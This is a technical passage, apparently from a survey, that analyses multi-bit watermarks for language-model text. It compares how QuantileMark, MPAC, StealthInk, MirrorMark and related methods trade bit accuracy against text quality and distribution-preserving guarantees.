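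The evening-out is only approximate in a text of limited length. If all 300 tokens have different contexts, the encoder uses the last bin 75 times on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5, so one text might use it 65 times and another 85. Zhu and colleagues prove a general bound on this variation. For 300 different contexts, the bound implies that the share of steps using a given bin differs from 25% by 10 percentage points or more in at most 0.5% of cases.

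Repeated contexts weaken this bound because each repeat of a context reuses the same bin. Zhu and colleagues account for this with an effective number of steps, T²/Σn², where T is the number of tokens and n is the number of times each distinct context occurs. If every context occurred three times, 300 tokens would count as 100 steps, and the bound would rise from 0.5% to 27%.

A simple remedy is to skip embedding when a context repeats. On long answers to questions, this lowered QuantileMark's perplexity from 2.76 to 2.64, close to the 2.65 of unwatermarked text. Bit accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 94.4%, so the remedy seems worth using.

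### How much a token can reveal about its bin

The bins also explain the limit from the discussion of message length, that a token with base probability p0 reveals at most −log2 p0 bits. Before seeing the token, the decoder considers all M bins equally likely, so its uncertainty is log2 M bits. The part of the token's stretch inside a bin can't be longer than the bin, so μ is at most 1/M. No bin can therefore have a probability above

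(1/M) / p0 = 1/(M p0)

after the decoder has seen the token. If no outcome has a probability above c, the entropy is at least log2(1/c). The remaining uncertainty is therefore at least log2(M p0) bits, and the token reveals at most

log2 M − log2(M p0) = −log2 p0

bits. It also can't reveal more than the log2 M bits that the decoder was missing. In our example with four bins, the limit is 0.32 bits for the 80% token and 2 bits for each of the others. The 80% token actually reveals only 0.18 bits, because its stretch ends partway through a bin.

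Using more bins makes better use of unlikely tokens, but it can't raise the limit for likely ones. We calculated how much an average token reveals in our example when the provider embeds 24 bits in 300 tokens with different symbol sizes.

| Bits per symbol | Bins | Information per token | Tokens per position | Information per message bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 bits | 12.5 | 3.0 bits |
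| 2 | 4 | 0.54 bits | 25 | 6.8 bits |
| 3 | 8 | 0.71 bits | 37.5 | 8.9 bits |
| 4 | 16 | 0.87 bits | 50 | 10.9 bits |

The information per token more than doubles when symbols go from one bit to two, and each later step adds much less. The information per token can't exceed the entropy of 1.02 bits, however many bins there are.

Zhu and colleagues tested these four symbol sizes on answers to questions. Two or three bits worked best, while four bits made the recovered message much less accurate. They argue that the limit leaves too little information in each token for 300 tokens to distinguish among 16 values. Xu and colleagues use two-bit symbols in XMark for a similar reason, since telling more lists apart requires more tokens.

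The limit explains why larger symbols stop helping, but it probably doesn't explain why four-bit symbols did so badly. In our table, the information per message bit is still rising at four bits, and with exact probabilities, splitting each bin in two can never lower it.

One possible cause is that errors in the rebuilt line matter more when bins are narrow. Zhu and colleagues run their detector on the answer without the original question, so its probabilities differ somewhat from the encoder's. If this moves a token's stretch by 0.05, the shift is a fifth of a bin with four bins but four fifths of a bin with 16. The decoder may then treat a rare token as strong evidence for the wrong bin. Repeating the test with the question included would show whether this is the cause.

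One-bit symbols instead made it harder to distinguish watermarked text from human writing. People often choose words that the model considers unlikely, and such a word seems to identify a bin with near certainty. With only two values per symbol, the decoder can easily find a message that happens to agree with many of these false signals, but such chance agreement is much rarer with four values.

### Results against MPAC and StealthInk

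The main test used 24-bit messages in 300 tokens, with 500 watermarked texts for each of two tasks. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue news articles from C4 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questions from LFQA, a collection of questions that need long answers. They compared QuantileMark with MPAC at δ = 2 and with StealthInk, a text-only method that preserves the base distribution on average over keys. QuantileMark and MPAC used two-bit symbols, and StealthInk used one-bit symbols.

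| Method | Bit accuracy, C4 | Perplexity, C4 | Bit accuracy, LFQA | Perplexity, LFQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 7.68 | – | 2.65 |
| MPAC | 97.0% | 10.35 | 87.7% | 3.79 |
| StealthInk | 90.0% | 8.24 | 74.5% | 2.64 |
| QuantileMark | 98.9% | 7.40 | 95.0% | 2.76 |

QuantileMark recovered the most bits on both tasks and kept perplexity close to that of unwatermarked text. On C4 its perplexity was slightly lower than without a watermark, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to random variation between samples. MPAC raised perplexity by 35% on C4 and 43% on LFQA. StealthInk also preserved quality fairly well, but it misread about a quarter of the bits on LFQA.

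Results were similar on other measures of quality. The language model GPT-4o rated LFQA answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were 4.12 for unwatermarked text, 4.11 for QuantileMark, 4.05 for StealthInk and 3.92 for MPAC. In translation from English to Romanian, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 17.55 without a watermark, 17.41 with QuantileMark and 16.89 with MPAC.

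Zhu and colleagues see the LFQA result as support for equal budgets, because the model's probabilities there are often more concentrated and the vocabulary lists' shares of the probability are more uneven. QuantileMark's lead over MPAC in bit accuracy grew from 1.9 percentage points on C4 to 7.3 on LFQA. But MPAC made 2.8 times as many bit errors as QuantileMark on C4 and 2.5 times as many on LFQA, so QuantileMark's relative advantage was no larger on LFQA, where equal budgets should matter most. The two tasks also used different models, so it is hard to attribute the change to entropy alone.

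Part of QuantileMark's advantage comes from its white-box decoder, which uses the model's token probabilities. At the step in our example, with one candidate in each vocabulary list and δ = 2, a token provides about 0.20 bits of information about the symbol to a decoder that has only the text and the key, and 0.32 bits to one that also has the model's probabilities. With QuantileMark's four equal bins, a token provides 0.54 bits. Access to the model therefore accounts for a little over a third of the difference between 0.20 and 0.54 bits at this step, and the different way of embedding the symbol accounts for the rest.

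## Embedding a symbol by transforming the sampler's randomness

QuantileMark confines each symbol value to one part of the probability line. Another approach lets every value use the whole line and uses the symbol to change the random number u that picks the token. The symbol can change which token comes up at a given step, but over many random numbers each token comes up as often as it would without a watermark.

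### Random numbers that stay uniform

An ordinary sampler gives every token its base probability as long as its input u is uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the encoder computes u from the key and the last few tokens, transforms it according to the symbol, and passes the result to the sampler. If the result is also uniform, every token keeps its base probability, whatever the symbol.

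Replacing u with 1 − u works because it only reverses the line. Adding 0.25 and wrapping any excess over 1 back to the start also works. Squaring u does not, because u² is below 0.25 whenever u is below 0.5, so half the draws would land in the first quarter of the line. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition that, for every message, the values of u that lead to a token must take up a share of the line equal to that token's base probability.

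The guarantee holds only on average over keys so, as with binomial encoding, two users who send the same prompt under one fixed key can still get answers of different quality.

### Three mappings for one bit

Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues write each token as a string of 17 binary digits, so the model makes 17 choices between 0 and 1 for each token. If p is the probability of a 1, the sampler outputs 1 when u is below p and 0 otherwise. The decoder recomputes u and gives the choice a score of ln(1/u) if the digit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. In text that has nothing to do with u, the average score is 1. In watermarked text it is

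∫₀ᵖ ln(1/u) du + ∫ₚ¹ ln(1/(1 − u)) du = 1 − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 1 plus the entropy of the choice, measured with natural logarithms. At p = 0.8 this is 1.50.

The decoder also needs the wrong symbol to score low, and this depends on how the two symbols' random numbers are related. In the MirrorMark paper, Jiang and colleagues compare three mappings:

- **Independent keys.** Each symbol has its own key and therefore its own u.
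- **Cyclic shift.** The symbols share one u, but one of them moves it by half the line, with wrapping. This is the one-bit case of DISC, the method of Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues.
- **Reflection.** One symbol uses u and the other uses 1 − u.

Suppose p = 0.8, the right symbol's number is 0.05 and the digit is 1. The right symbol scores ln(1/0.05) = 3.00. The wrong symbol's number is 0.55 with a shift, which scores 0.60, and 0.95 with reflection, which scores 0.05.

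The table gives the averages at p = 0.8. The scores and gaps follow from Jiang and colleagues' formulas, and we calculated the last two columns ourselves.

| Mapping | Right symbol's score | Wrong symbol's score | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Lead after 25 choices, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent keys | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| Cyclic shift | 1.50 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.78 | 1.6 |
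| Reflection | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 3.3 |

Reflection doubles the gap of independent keys without adding noise. The shift has a slightly larger gap than independent keys but also more noise, so it is no more reliable at this value of p. After 25 such choices, the decoder would pick the wrong symbol about 5% of the time with independent keys or the shift, and less than 0.1% of the time with reflection.

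The ranking depends on p. At p = 0.5, a shift by half the line exactly swaps the stretches for 0 and 1, and the shift and the reflection both have an average gap of 1.39. At p = 0.99, even reflection has an average gap of only 0.11, because the outcome is nearly certain.

Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues tested DISC on simulated digits with random probabilities instead of text from a language model. In 10,000 runs for each length, they recovered one-bit messages without error from the equivalent of 6 tokens and four-bit messages from 20. If they drew the probabilities uniformly, each simulated token had about 12 bits of entropy by our calculation, several times as much as a token of real text. These results show that the decoder works, but not how many tokens it would need in practice.

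### Reflection with a whole vocabulary

MirrorMark avoids binary digits by applying the reflection to samplers that already existed for yes-or-no watermarks. One of these is Gumbel-max sampling, which Scott Aaronson proposed for watermarking in 2022. It gives every token v its own random number u_v and outputs the token with the largest value of

u_v^(1/p0(v)).

The sampler computes a random value −ln(u_v)/p0(v) for each token v and picks the token with the smallest value. Likelier tokens get smaller values on average, and each token v is picked with probability exactly p0(v).

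The encoder embeds one bit by using either all the numbers u_v or all the numbers 1 − u_v. The following example is ours and uses the same four candidates as before.

| Token | u | Result with u | 1 − u | Result with 1 − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% token | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 10% token | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| First 5% token | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Second 5% token | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

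One bit value produces the first 5% token here, and the other produces the 80% token. The decoder needs only the random number of the token in the text, not the model. It scores each candidate symbol with −ln(1 − x), where x is that number after the symbol's transformation. If it finds the first 5% token, the bit value that uses u scores 3.51 and the other scores 0.03.

With Gumbel-max sampling, a user who asks the same question twice could get the same answer, because the key, the prompt and the message together determine the token chosen at every watermarked step. MirrorMark samples the first four tokens normally, which allows some variety. Jiang and colleagues also tested MirrorMark with tournament sampling, the method behind Google's SynthID watermark. Tournament sampling draws many candidates from the base distribution and pairs them off in 30 rounds, and the candidate with the larger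 keyed number wins each match. The initial draw is random, so the answer can vary.

### Why larger symbols cannot have exact opposites

With more than two symbol values, the wrong values can't all be opposites of the right one. If the right value's number were x, every wrong value would have 1 − x, and the decoder couldn't tell the wrong values apart. MirrorMark therefore spaces the values evenly. For a symbol M of m bits, it sets ψ = M/2^(m+1) and transforms each random number into

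(2ψ − u) mod 1,

where "mod 1" means wrapping the result into the range from 0 to 1. With two-bit symbols, 2ψ is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so u = 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 or 0.85. Even spacing makes the smallest distance between two values as large as possible, because 2^m points on a circle of length 1 must include two that are at most 1/2^m apart.

Jiang and colleagues show in an appendix that the transformed numbers for any two symbols differ by a fixed shift. Reflecting u first makes no statistical difference, because 1 − u has the same distribution as u. For symbols of two or more bits, MirrorMark therefore also shifts the random values, and it does not get the doubled gap of the one-bit case.

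The spacing still helps, because a wrong symbol can never have a number close to 1 at the same step as the right one. If the right symbol's number is 0.98, the wrong symbols have 0.23, 0.48 and 0.73. The right symbol then scores 3.91, and the wrong ones score 0.26, 0.65 and 1.31, an average of 0.74. Their scores would average 1 if the numbers were unrelated.

The cyclic shift of Fernandez and colleagues lacks this property because it moves the random numbers between tokens, so a token's number under a wrong message is unrelated to its number under the right one. Jiang and colleagues compared the two mappings using the same Gumbel-max sampler and a single message position. MirrorMark had higher bit accuracy throughout, and its advantage grew with symbol size. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to MirrorMark making wrong symbols complementary to the right one. That is exactly true only for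 one-bit symbols, so the even spacing of the values is a better explanation for larger ones.

All symbol values are equally easy to recover on average over keys, because changing the value only relabels the candidates. One test by Jiang and colleagues seems to contradict this, since they decoded 96% of the 0s but only 92% of the 1s in 50-token answers from Gemma-7B-it. If they used 500 texts, as in their main experiments, with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When they tried the general formula on one-bit symbols, the rates were closer, at 96% and 95%.

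### Changing the probabilities without changing the average

Some watermarks alter the probabilities at each step but make the changes cancel out over random keys. One of them is StealthInk, introduced by Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *StealthInk*. The encoder does the following at each step:

1. It uses the key and the recent tokens to put the vocabulary in random order, and lays the tokens out on the probability line in that order.
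2. It cuts the ordered vocabulary into 2^m lists with equal numbers of tokens, one for each symbol value. The current symbol's list is the red list.
3. It removes the stretch of the line that the red list occupies, and doubles the stretch at the same distance from the other end.
4. Where the two stretches overlap, it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To give an example of our own with a one-bit symbol, suppose the random order of the four candidates is 10%, 5%, 80%, 5%.

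| Symbol | 10% token | First 5% token | 80% token | Second 5% token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first two tokens are red) | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 (last two tokens are red) | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0% |

The decoder uses only the text and the key to look for the list whose tokens appear least often in the text. In the example, symbol 1 puts the 80% token on the red list, but the token still has a 70% probability because of the overlap. If the model writes that token, the decoder counts it as evidence for the wrong symbol.

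The 2025 definition by Jiang and colleagues requires that, for every fixed message, the token distribution averaged over the random orders equal the base distribution. We checked this by applying their formula to all 24 orders of the four candidates, treating them as the whole vocabulary. With one-bit symbols, the 80% token has an average probability of exactly 80% for both values. With two-bit symbols, which they use in their illustration, the average is 77.1% for values 0 and 3 and 82.9% for values 1 and 2.

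StealthInk's published formula therefore doesn't seem to meet its own definition for two-bit symbols. Users with many 0s and 3s in their numbers would get slightly more surprising text than users with many 1s and 2s, whichever key the provider draws. The average over all four values is still 80%, so using the key to relabel the values at each step, as QuantileMark does, would remove the difference. The comparisons below use StealthInk with one-bit symbols, which don't have this problem.

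*BiMark*, on which WeaveMark builds, adjusts probabilities in layers and uses a keyed coin toss to make the adjustments cancel on average. If one half of the vocabulary, V0, holds 85% of the probability, for instance, a layer might raise that share to 95% or lower it to 75%, depending on the toss.

The message bit can't determine on its own which half of the vocabulary, V0 or V1, to favour, because a message with many 1s would favour V1 too often. BiMark therefore combines the bit with the coin toss, called the mask, using XOR, which gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match. If the message bit is 1, the encoder favours V1 when the mask is 0 and V0 when the mask is 1. If the message bit is 0, it does the opposite. The decoder recomputes the mask, checks which half contains the token, and XORs that half's number with the mask to get a vote for the message bit.

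MC2Mark (Cui et al., 2026) extends McMark, a yes-or-no watermark, to longer messages. Like BiMark, it applies several layers of adjustments that preserve the base distribution on average over keys. Gloaguen et al. used ten layers for each method and split 32-bit messages into four segments for MC2Mark.

### Conflicting results for MirrorMark

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues embedded 36 bits in 300-token news articles from LLaMA-2-7B. MirrorMark with Gumbel-max sampling recovered 98.4% of the bits, compared with 93.5% for MPAC and 89.0% for StealthInk. Its text had a perplexity of 7.05, close to the 7.28 of unwatermarked text, while MPAC's had 9.20. The text was slightly more repetitive than without a watermark, but GPT-4o's ratings showed no clear loss of quality. MirrorMark with tournament sampling recovered between 97% and 98% of the bits, depending on the decoder, and left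 repetition almost unchanged.

Gloaguen and colleagues got much worse results when they compared methods that preserve the base distribution. Their version of MirrorMark recovered 69.9% of the bits when they embedded 32 bits in answers of 250 to 350 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows both experiments and how much each method slowed generation in a separate test by Gloaguen and colleagues with 16-bit messages.

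| Method | Bit accuracy, LLaMA-2-7B, 36 bits | Bit accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B, 32 bits | Generation time compared with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorMark, Gumbel-max | 98.4% | 69.9% | 19.1 times |
| StealthInk | 89.0% | 67.8% | 3.2 times |
| BiMark | – | 76.2% | 7.6 times |
| MC2Mark | – | 76.2% | 14.4 times |
| Binomial encoding, tournament sampling | – | 79.3% | 24.1 times |

None of these methods recovered more than 0.3% of the 32-bit messages in full in the second experiment. Message length can't explain MirrorMark's drop, because Gloaguen and colleagues embedded fewer bits in texts of about the same length.

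Temperature probably explains most of the difference. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, while Gloaguen and colleagues used 0.7, which leaves less room for a message. Gloaguen and colleagues also varied only the temperature in one test. They counted a bit as recovered only if it was correct and evidence that strong would occur by chance in at most 1% of unwatermarked texts. By this measure, MirrorMark recovered 3.4% of the bits at a temperature of 0.7 and 71.6% at a temperature of 1. Even random guesses for the remaining bits at the higher temperature would bring the total correct to about 86%.

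Jiang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature of LLaMA-2-7B from 1 to 0.7 reduced the entropy of its news articles from about 2.5 to 1.3 bits per token. Using their formula for the expected Gumbel-max score, we estimate that this halves the signal in each token, so the decoder would need roughly four times as many tokens for the same reliability.

The model and the task also matter. Llama-3.1-8B was answering questions, which usually leaves a model less choice than continuing a news article. When Jiang and colleagues had Gemma-7B-it answer questions from the same collection, the entropy was only about 0.8 bits per token, even at a temperature of 1. They recovered one-bit messages correctly from 50 tokens of these answers only 94% of the time, whereas they always recovered them from the same length of LLaMA-2-7B's news text.

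Gloaguen and colleagues had no official code for MirrorMark and wrote their own, which could account for part of the gap. They cite the MirrorMark paper under a different title, so they may have followed another version. They also seem to have used one-bit symbols, which leave only about 9 tokens for each of the 32 message positions, whereas Jiang and colleagues recommend two-bit symbols. But the much better result at a temperature of 1 makes a serious programming error unlikely.

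A large drop can also occur without a rewrite from scratch. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted the original BiMark code, but BiMark still did much worse in their tests than in Park and colleagues' tests. This doesn't explain why MirrorMark did worse than BiMark. Running the original MirrorMark code on the same questions at both temperatures would show how much of the difference comes from the reimplementation.

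For a provider, the deployed model's temperature may matter more than the choice among these methods. A watermark tested at temperature 1 could lose most of its accuracy in a chatbot that runs at 0.7. These methods can't compensate by changing the model's probabilities without giving up the guarantee that the text keeps its original distribution.

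## What message-unbiasedness says and what it leaves open

A watermark that preserves the base distribution does so only on average. For methods that transform the sampler's random numbers, the average is over keys. But a provider may use one key for millions of texts, so this average mostly covers keys the provider never used. QuantileMark also preserves the base distribution on average over messages for each key. That guarantee applies to the provider's actual users as a group, but not to any one user, since each has only one message.

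### The two definitions

Zhu and colleagues define message-unbiasedness for a single step. Take any context, meaning the prompt and the text so far, and any key. Draw the symbol s at random, with all M values equally likely, and let φ(s) be the bin that the key assigns to it. The watermark is message-unbiased at this step if, for every token v,

average over s of p(v | φ(s)) = p0(v),

where p(v | r) is the probability of v when the encoder draws from bin r. The equation must hold separately for each context, key and token. If a token is too likely under one key and too unlikely under another, the watermark fails, even if the two errors cancel out.

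Cipher-unbiasedness swaps the roles of symbol and key. It comes from StealthInk, in which the "cipher" is the random order of the vocabulary that the key generates. Take any context and any symbol s, and draw the key's random numbers Z afresh. If Φ_Z(s) is the resulting bin, then for every token v,

average over Z of p(v | Φ_Z(s)) = p0(v).

This must hold for each symbol separately. Gilani and colleagues impose a condition of the same kind on ArcMark.

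We can picture both definitions as a grid with a row for each key and a column for each symbol value. Each cell contains the distribution the encoder would sample from. Message-unbiasedness means that every row averages to the base distribution, and cipher-unbiasedness means that every column does. Under either definition, individual cells can differ from the base distribution. In this form, the definitions also apply to watermarks that don't use bins.

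### Why equal bins give the right average

Zhu and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that QuantileMark is message-unbiased. Their proof starts from the formula p(v | r) = M μ(v, r), where μ(v, r) is the length of the part of v's stretch that lies in bin r.

1. All M symbols are equally likely, so the average is (1/M) Σ p(v | φ(s)), summed over s.
2. Inserting the formula gives (1/M) Σ M μ(v, φ(s)) = Σ μ(v, φ(s)). The factors M and 1/M cancel because every bin has the same length.
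3. The key assigns each symbol a different bin. As s runs through its M values, φ(s) therefore hits every bin exactly once, and the sum becomes Σ μ(v, r) over all bins r.
4. The bins cover the line without gaps or overlaps, so the pieces of v's stretch add up to its full length, p0(v).

In the earlier example with candidates at 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the 80% token has a probability of 100% in three bins and 20% in the fourth, which averages to 80%. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the tokens on the line or on φ being random.

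The property also limits how much a single symbol can raise a token's probability at each step. Probabilities can't be negative, so if M of them average to p0(v), none can exceed M × p0(v). With two-bit symbols, no message can make a token more than four times as likely as it is under the model. MPAC has no such limit, and in the same example it raises a 5% token to 28%. Even with the property, a symbol can reduce a token's probability to zero.

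The same condition appears in steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) includes a theorem that a steganographic encoder is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a joint distribution of hidden message and visible text in which each has its required distribution on its own. A message-unbiased step is a coupling of a uniform symbol with a token from the base distribution. A second theorem states that the couplings with the lowest joint entropy reveal the most about the message. For the four-token example, we found that QuantileMark's sorted bins are the best possible coupling, so its 0.54 bits per token is the most that any message-unbiased watermark with four symbol values could achieve.

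### Why vocabulary lists fail

A watermark that splits the vocabulary into M lists and adds a bias is message-unbiased only in a special case, which we can derive directly. Let q_j be the share of the base distribution in list j, and let λ = e^δ be the factor by which the encoder multiplies the weights in the favoured list. If the symbol is s, the weights add up to

D_s = 1 + (λ − 1) q_s.

A token v in list j has a probability of λ p0(v) / D_j when the symbol favours its list, and p0(v) / D_s when the symbol favours another list s. The average over all M symbols is

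(p0(v) / M) × [Σ 1/D_s + (λ − 1)/D_j].

This equals p0(v) only if the bracket equals M. The sum inside the bracket is the same for every token, so (λ − 1)/D_j must be the same for every list. With a positive bias, that requires all the q_j to be equal, so each list must hold 1/M of the probability. Conversely, if every q_j is 1/M, then D = (M + λ − 1)/M, and the bracket is (M + λ − 1)/D = M.

An exception arises when the sampler allows only the most likely tokens, because some lists may contain none of them. A symbol that favours such a list leaves the distribution unchanged, and only the remaining lists need equal shares.

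In the four-token example, with one candidate per list and δ = 2, the average probability of the 80% token is (96.7% + 48.8% + 60.6% + 60.6%) / 4 = 66.7%. The 10% token rises to an average of 15.5%, and each 5% token to 8.9%. A weaker bias of δ = 1 reduces the error, but the 80% token still falls to 77%.

Reshuffling the lists with the key doesn't remove this error. The bracket is smaller for lists with larger shares, so tokens in the heaviest list lose probability on average unless the shares are equal. A token with 80% probability is in the heaviest list however the key shuffles the vocabulary, so its losses don't cancel out across keys. MPAC's lists therefore meet neither definition.

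### Neither property implies the other

Suppose QuantileMark used equal bins but always gave symbol 0 the first bin, symbol 1 the second, and so on. The watermark would still be message-unbiased, because each symbol would have its own bin and Lemma 1 would hold. But it would not be cipher-unbiased, because symbol 3 would get the last bin under every key, and averaging over keys would leave the 80% token at 20% for that symbol.

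Random relabelling fixes this. Zhu and colleagues prove in Lemma 3 that a watermark with equal bins is cipher-unbiased if each fixed symbol is equally likely to land in any bin. Rotating the labels by a random amount would be enough to meet this condition, so a full shuffle of the bins is unnecessary. With four bins, there are four possible rotations, compared with 24 possible orders.

StealthInk with two-bit symbols seems to be a published example that is also message-unbiased but not unbiased on average over keys. Across all symbols, the intervals of the probability line that its encoder removes cover the line exactly once, and so do the mirror-image intervals that it doubles. The changes therefore cancel for every key, so StealthInk is message-unbiased for any symbol size. For two-bit symbols, however, our earlier calculation showed that its average over keys differs from the model's distribution,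 so it fails the definition that Jiang and colleagues wrote for it.

The reverse case is Gumbel-max sampling with reflected random numbers, which MirrorMark uses for one-bit symbols. Jiang and colleagues designed it to give the right average over keys for each symbol, but once the key is fixed, the choice of token is no longer random. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that in yes-or-no watermarks, Gumbel-max sampling with a fixed key can produce only one token at a given step.

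With M symbol values, a fixed key can therefore produce at most M different tokens, and each token's probability, averaged over the symbols, is a multiple of 1/M. In our earlier Gumbel-max example, one bit value produced a 5% token and the other produced the 80% token. Averaged over the two bit values, each of these tokens has a probability of 50% and the other two candidates can't occur, so the watermark is not message-unbiased even though it is cipher-unbiased.

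In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026) lay the tokens out on the probability line in a secret random order for a 0 and in the reverse order for a 1, then pick the token at a random point that the key determines. They prove that every fixed message gives the model's own text distribution, and call this stronger than equality after averaging over messages. It is stronger than getting the right average over the whole grid of keys and symbols, but it doesn't imply that each row, the average over symbols under one key, is right. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the secret order puts the 80% token first, and the random point is 0.9. A 0 then gives the 20% token and a 1 gives the 80% token, so under this key each token has an average probability of 50% over the two symbols. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem assumes a fresh secret seed for each document and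 doesn't apply to one realised key.

*BiMark* can fail in the same way, because it uses one message bit to set the direction of several layers of adjustments. Suppose there are four equally likely tokens, a to d, and two layers at the full strength used in BiMark's experiments. The first layer splits the tokens into {a, b} and {c, d}, and the second into {a, c} and {b, d}. Under some keys, one bit value favours {a, b} and then {a, c}, which leaves only a, while the other favours the opposite halves and leaves only d. Tokens b and c never appear under such a key, although a single layer would give the right average over the two bit values.

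| Watermark | Right average over symbols for every key | Right average over keys for every symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary lists with a bias | No | No |
| Equal bins without relabelling | Yes | No |
| StealthInk, two-bit symbols | Yes | No |
| Gumbel-max with reflection | No | Yes |
| PIVOT | No | Yes |
| BiMark, several layers | No | Yes |
| StealthInk, one-bit symbols | Yes | Yes |
| QuantileMark | Yes | Yes |

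### From one step to a whole text

Both definitions concern a single step, and a watermark can preserve the model's average distribution at every step without preserving the distribution of the whole text. Suppose two steps carry the same binary symbol, and at each step the model chooses between a and b with equal probability. Ordinary sampling produces aa, ab, ba and bb a quarter of the time each. With two equal bins, one symbol value gives a and the other gives b. If the key assigns the bins in the same way at both steps, the text is always aa or bb. If the key swaps the bins at the second step, the text is always ab or ba. In both cases, each step still has a 50% chance of a on average over the symbol values, so the watermark is message-unbiased at both steps.

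Averaging over keys works better here. *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average at each step, it also preserves them on average for the whole text, provided that the random numbers at different steps are independent. This is because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities at its steps, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. A key can supply fresh random numbers for each new context. A 24-bit message has only 12 four-valued symbols for 300 steps, so the steps must reuse symbols and aren't independent.

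A useful watermark can guarantee message-unbiasedness only for single steps, not for whole texts. If the guarantee held for whole texts, then for the provider's actual key, texts with random messages would have exactly the same distribution as the model's ordinary output. Any detector would report a watermark equally often in both, even with the key. The evidence that identifies a watermark comes from steps that agree on the same symbol, and this agreement excludes ab and ba.

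### Repeated contexts

The text-level guarantee over keys also fails if a context repeats, because the context hash then gives the same message position and the same bin. If both steps in the example have the same context, the text is aa or bb under every key, so ab and ba still have probability zero after averaging over keys. Hu and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every step uses the same random numbers, so a source of fair coin tosses produces only 0s or only 1s.

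The remedy is to watermark each context only once. The encoder keeps a list of the contexts it has used and samples from the base distribution when one repeats. The decoder rebuilds the list from the text and ignores those steps.

With QuantileMark, skipping lowered perplexity from 2.759 to 2.644, about the level of unwatermarked text, and bit accuracy from 0.950 to 0.944. Zhu and colleagues take the lower perplexity as confirmation that skipping reduces the bias, but chance could explain much of the drop. The drop is 4.2%, and in their news-article test QuantileMark's perplexity was 3.6% below that of unwatermarked text, a difference they attribute to random variation. The theoretical reason for skipping doesn't depend on this measurement.

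Bit errors rose modestly, by about 12%, and we calculate that the share of messages recovered in full would fall from 39% to 35% if symbol errors are independent.

### The same prompt twice

StealthInk's encoder starts a new list of contexts for each answer, so skipping repeated contexts protects a single text but not a series of texts. Suppose a user sends the same prompt 100 times, and the first watermarked step is the one in our four-token example. The key, the context and the user's number are the same each time, so QuantileMark always draws from the same bin. One user would get the 80% token all 100 times, and another, whose symbol falls in the last bin, would get it about 20 times. Both definitions hold even though neither user's tokens follow the model's real distribution.

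Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that this problem is unavoidable if a watermark reuses the same random numbers. They distinguish watermarks that preserve the distribution for one step, for one text and for many texts, and show that reuse rules out the last kind. A follow-up, *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), likewise states that a watermark with a fixed key can't both be detectable and preserve the distribution when someone keeps sending the same prompt. Using a new key for every text would avoid this, but the detector would have to try all the keys, and each one adds another chance of a false positive.

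The size of the effect depends on how much randomness remains after the key is fixed. In 2024, Wu and colleagues generated 100 summaries for each of 1,000 prompts and measured how far a watermark shifted the average perplexity for each prompt. Two sets of unwatermarked summaries differed by 0.30 on average. Gumbel-max sampling increased this to 1.89, close to the 2.08 for a green list with δ = 2, even though only Gumbel-max matches the model's original distribution when averaged over keys. A method that discards half of the probability line and samples at random from the rest reached only 0.38.

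QuantileMark also samples freely within a bin, but larger symbols restrict this sampling more. In the four-token example, we calculate that fixing the key and the message moves an average of 20% of the probability to other tokens with two bins, and 30% with four. Gumbel-max sampling moves 34.5%.

Sharing the list of used contexts across all requests is one way to reduce repetition. Jiang and colleagues object that this shrinks the supply of new contexts, so the provider has to replace the key from time to time and keep track of the old ones. For StealthInk, they suggest embedding the fastest-changing part of a timestamp, such as the seconds, in the first tokens of each answer, so that the same user has a different symbol there each time.

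Message-unbiasedness has a practical use when the message includes a timestamp as well as a user number. If the timestamp symbol is close to uniformly random from one request to the next, a message-unbiased watermark gives each user the base distribution at the step that carries it, even under a fixed key. Gumbel-max sampling with reflection would not, because it could still produce only two tokens at that step. But the timestamp takes up part of the message, and steps that carry the user number remain distorted whenever their contexts repeat.

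### User numbers are not random

Lemma 1 assumes, as Zhu and colleagues state, that all symbol values are equally common across messages. A provider that numbers its accounts in order violates this assumption. If it numbers 10 million accounts from 0 using 24 bits, the highest number is 9,999,999 out of a possible 16,777,215, so the first two-bit symbol is 0 or 1 for most accounts and never 3.

In our calculation for a step like our four-token example that carries the first symbol, this makes the average probability of the 80% token over all accounts depend on which symbol value the key assigns to the last bin.

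| Value in the last bin | Share of accounts with that value | Average probability of the 80% token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9% | 66% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 66% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 87% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |

The problem is worse for a small provider. With 1,000 accounts, the first seven of the twelve symbols are 0 for every user, so more than half of the steps don't help distinguish one user from another.

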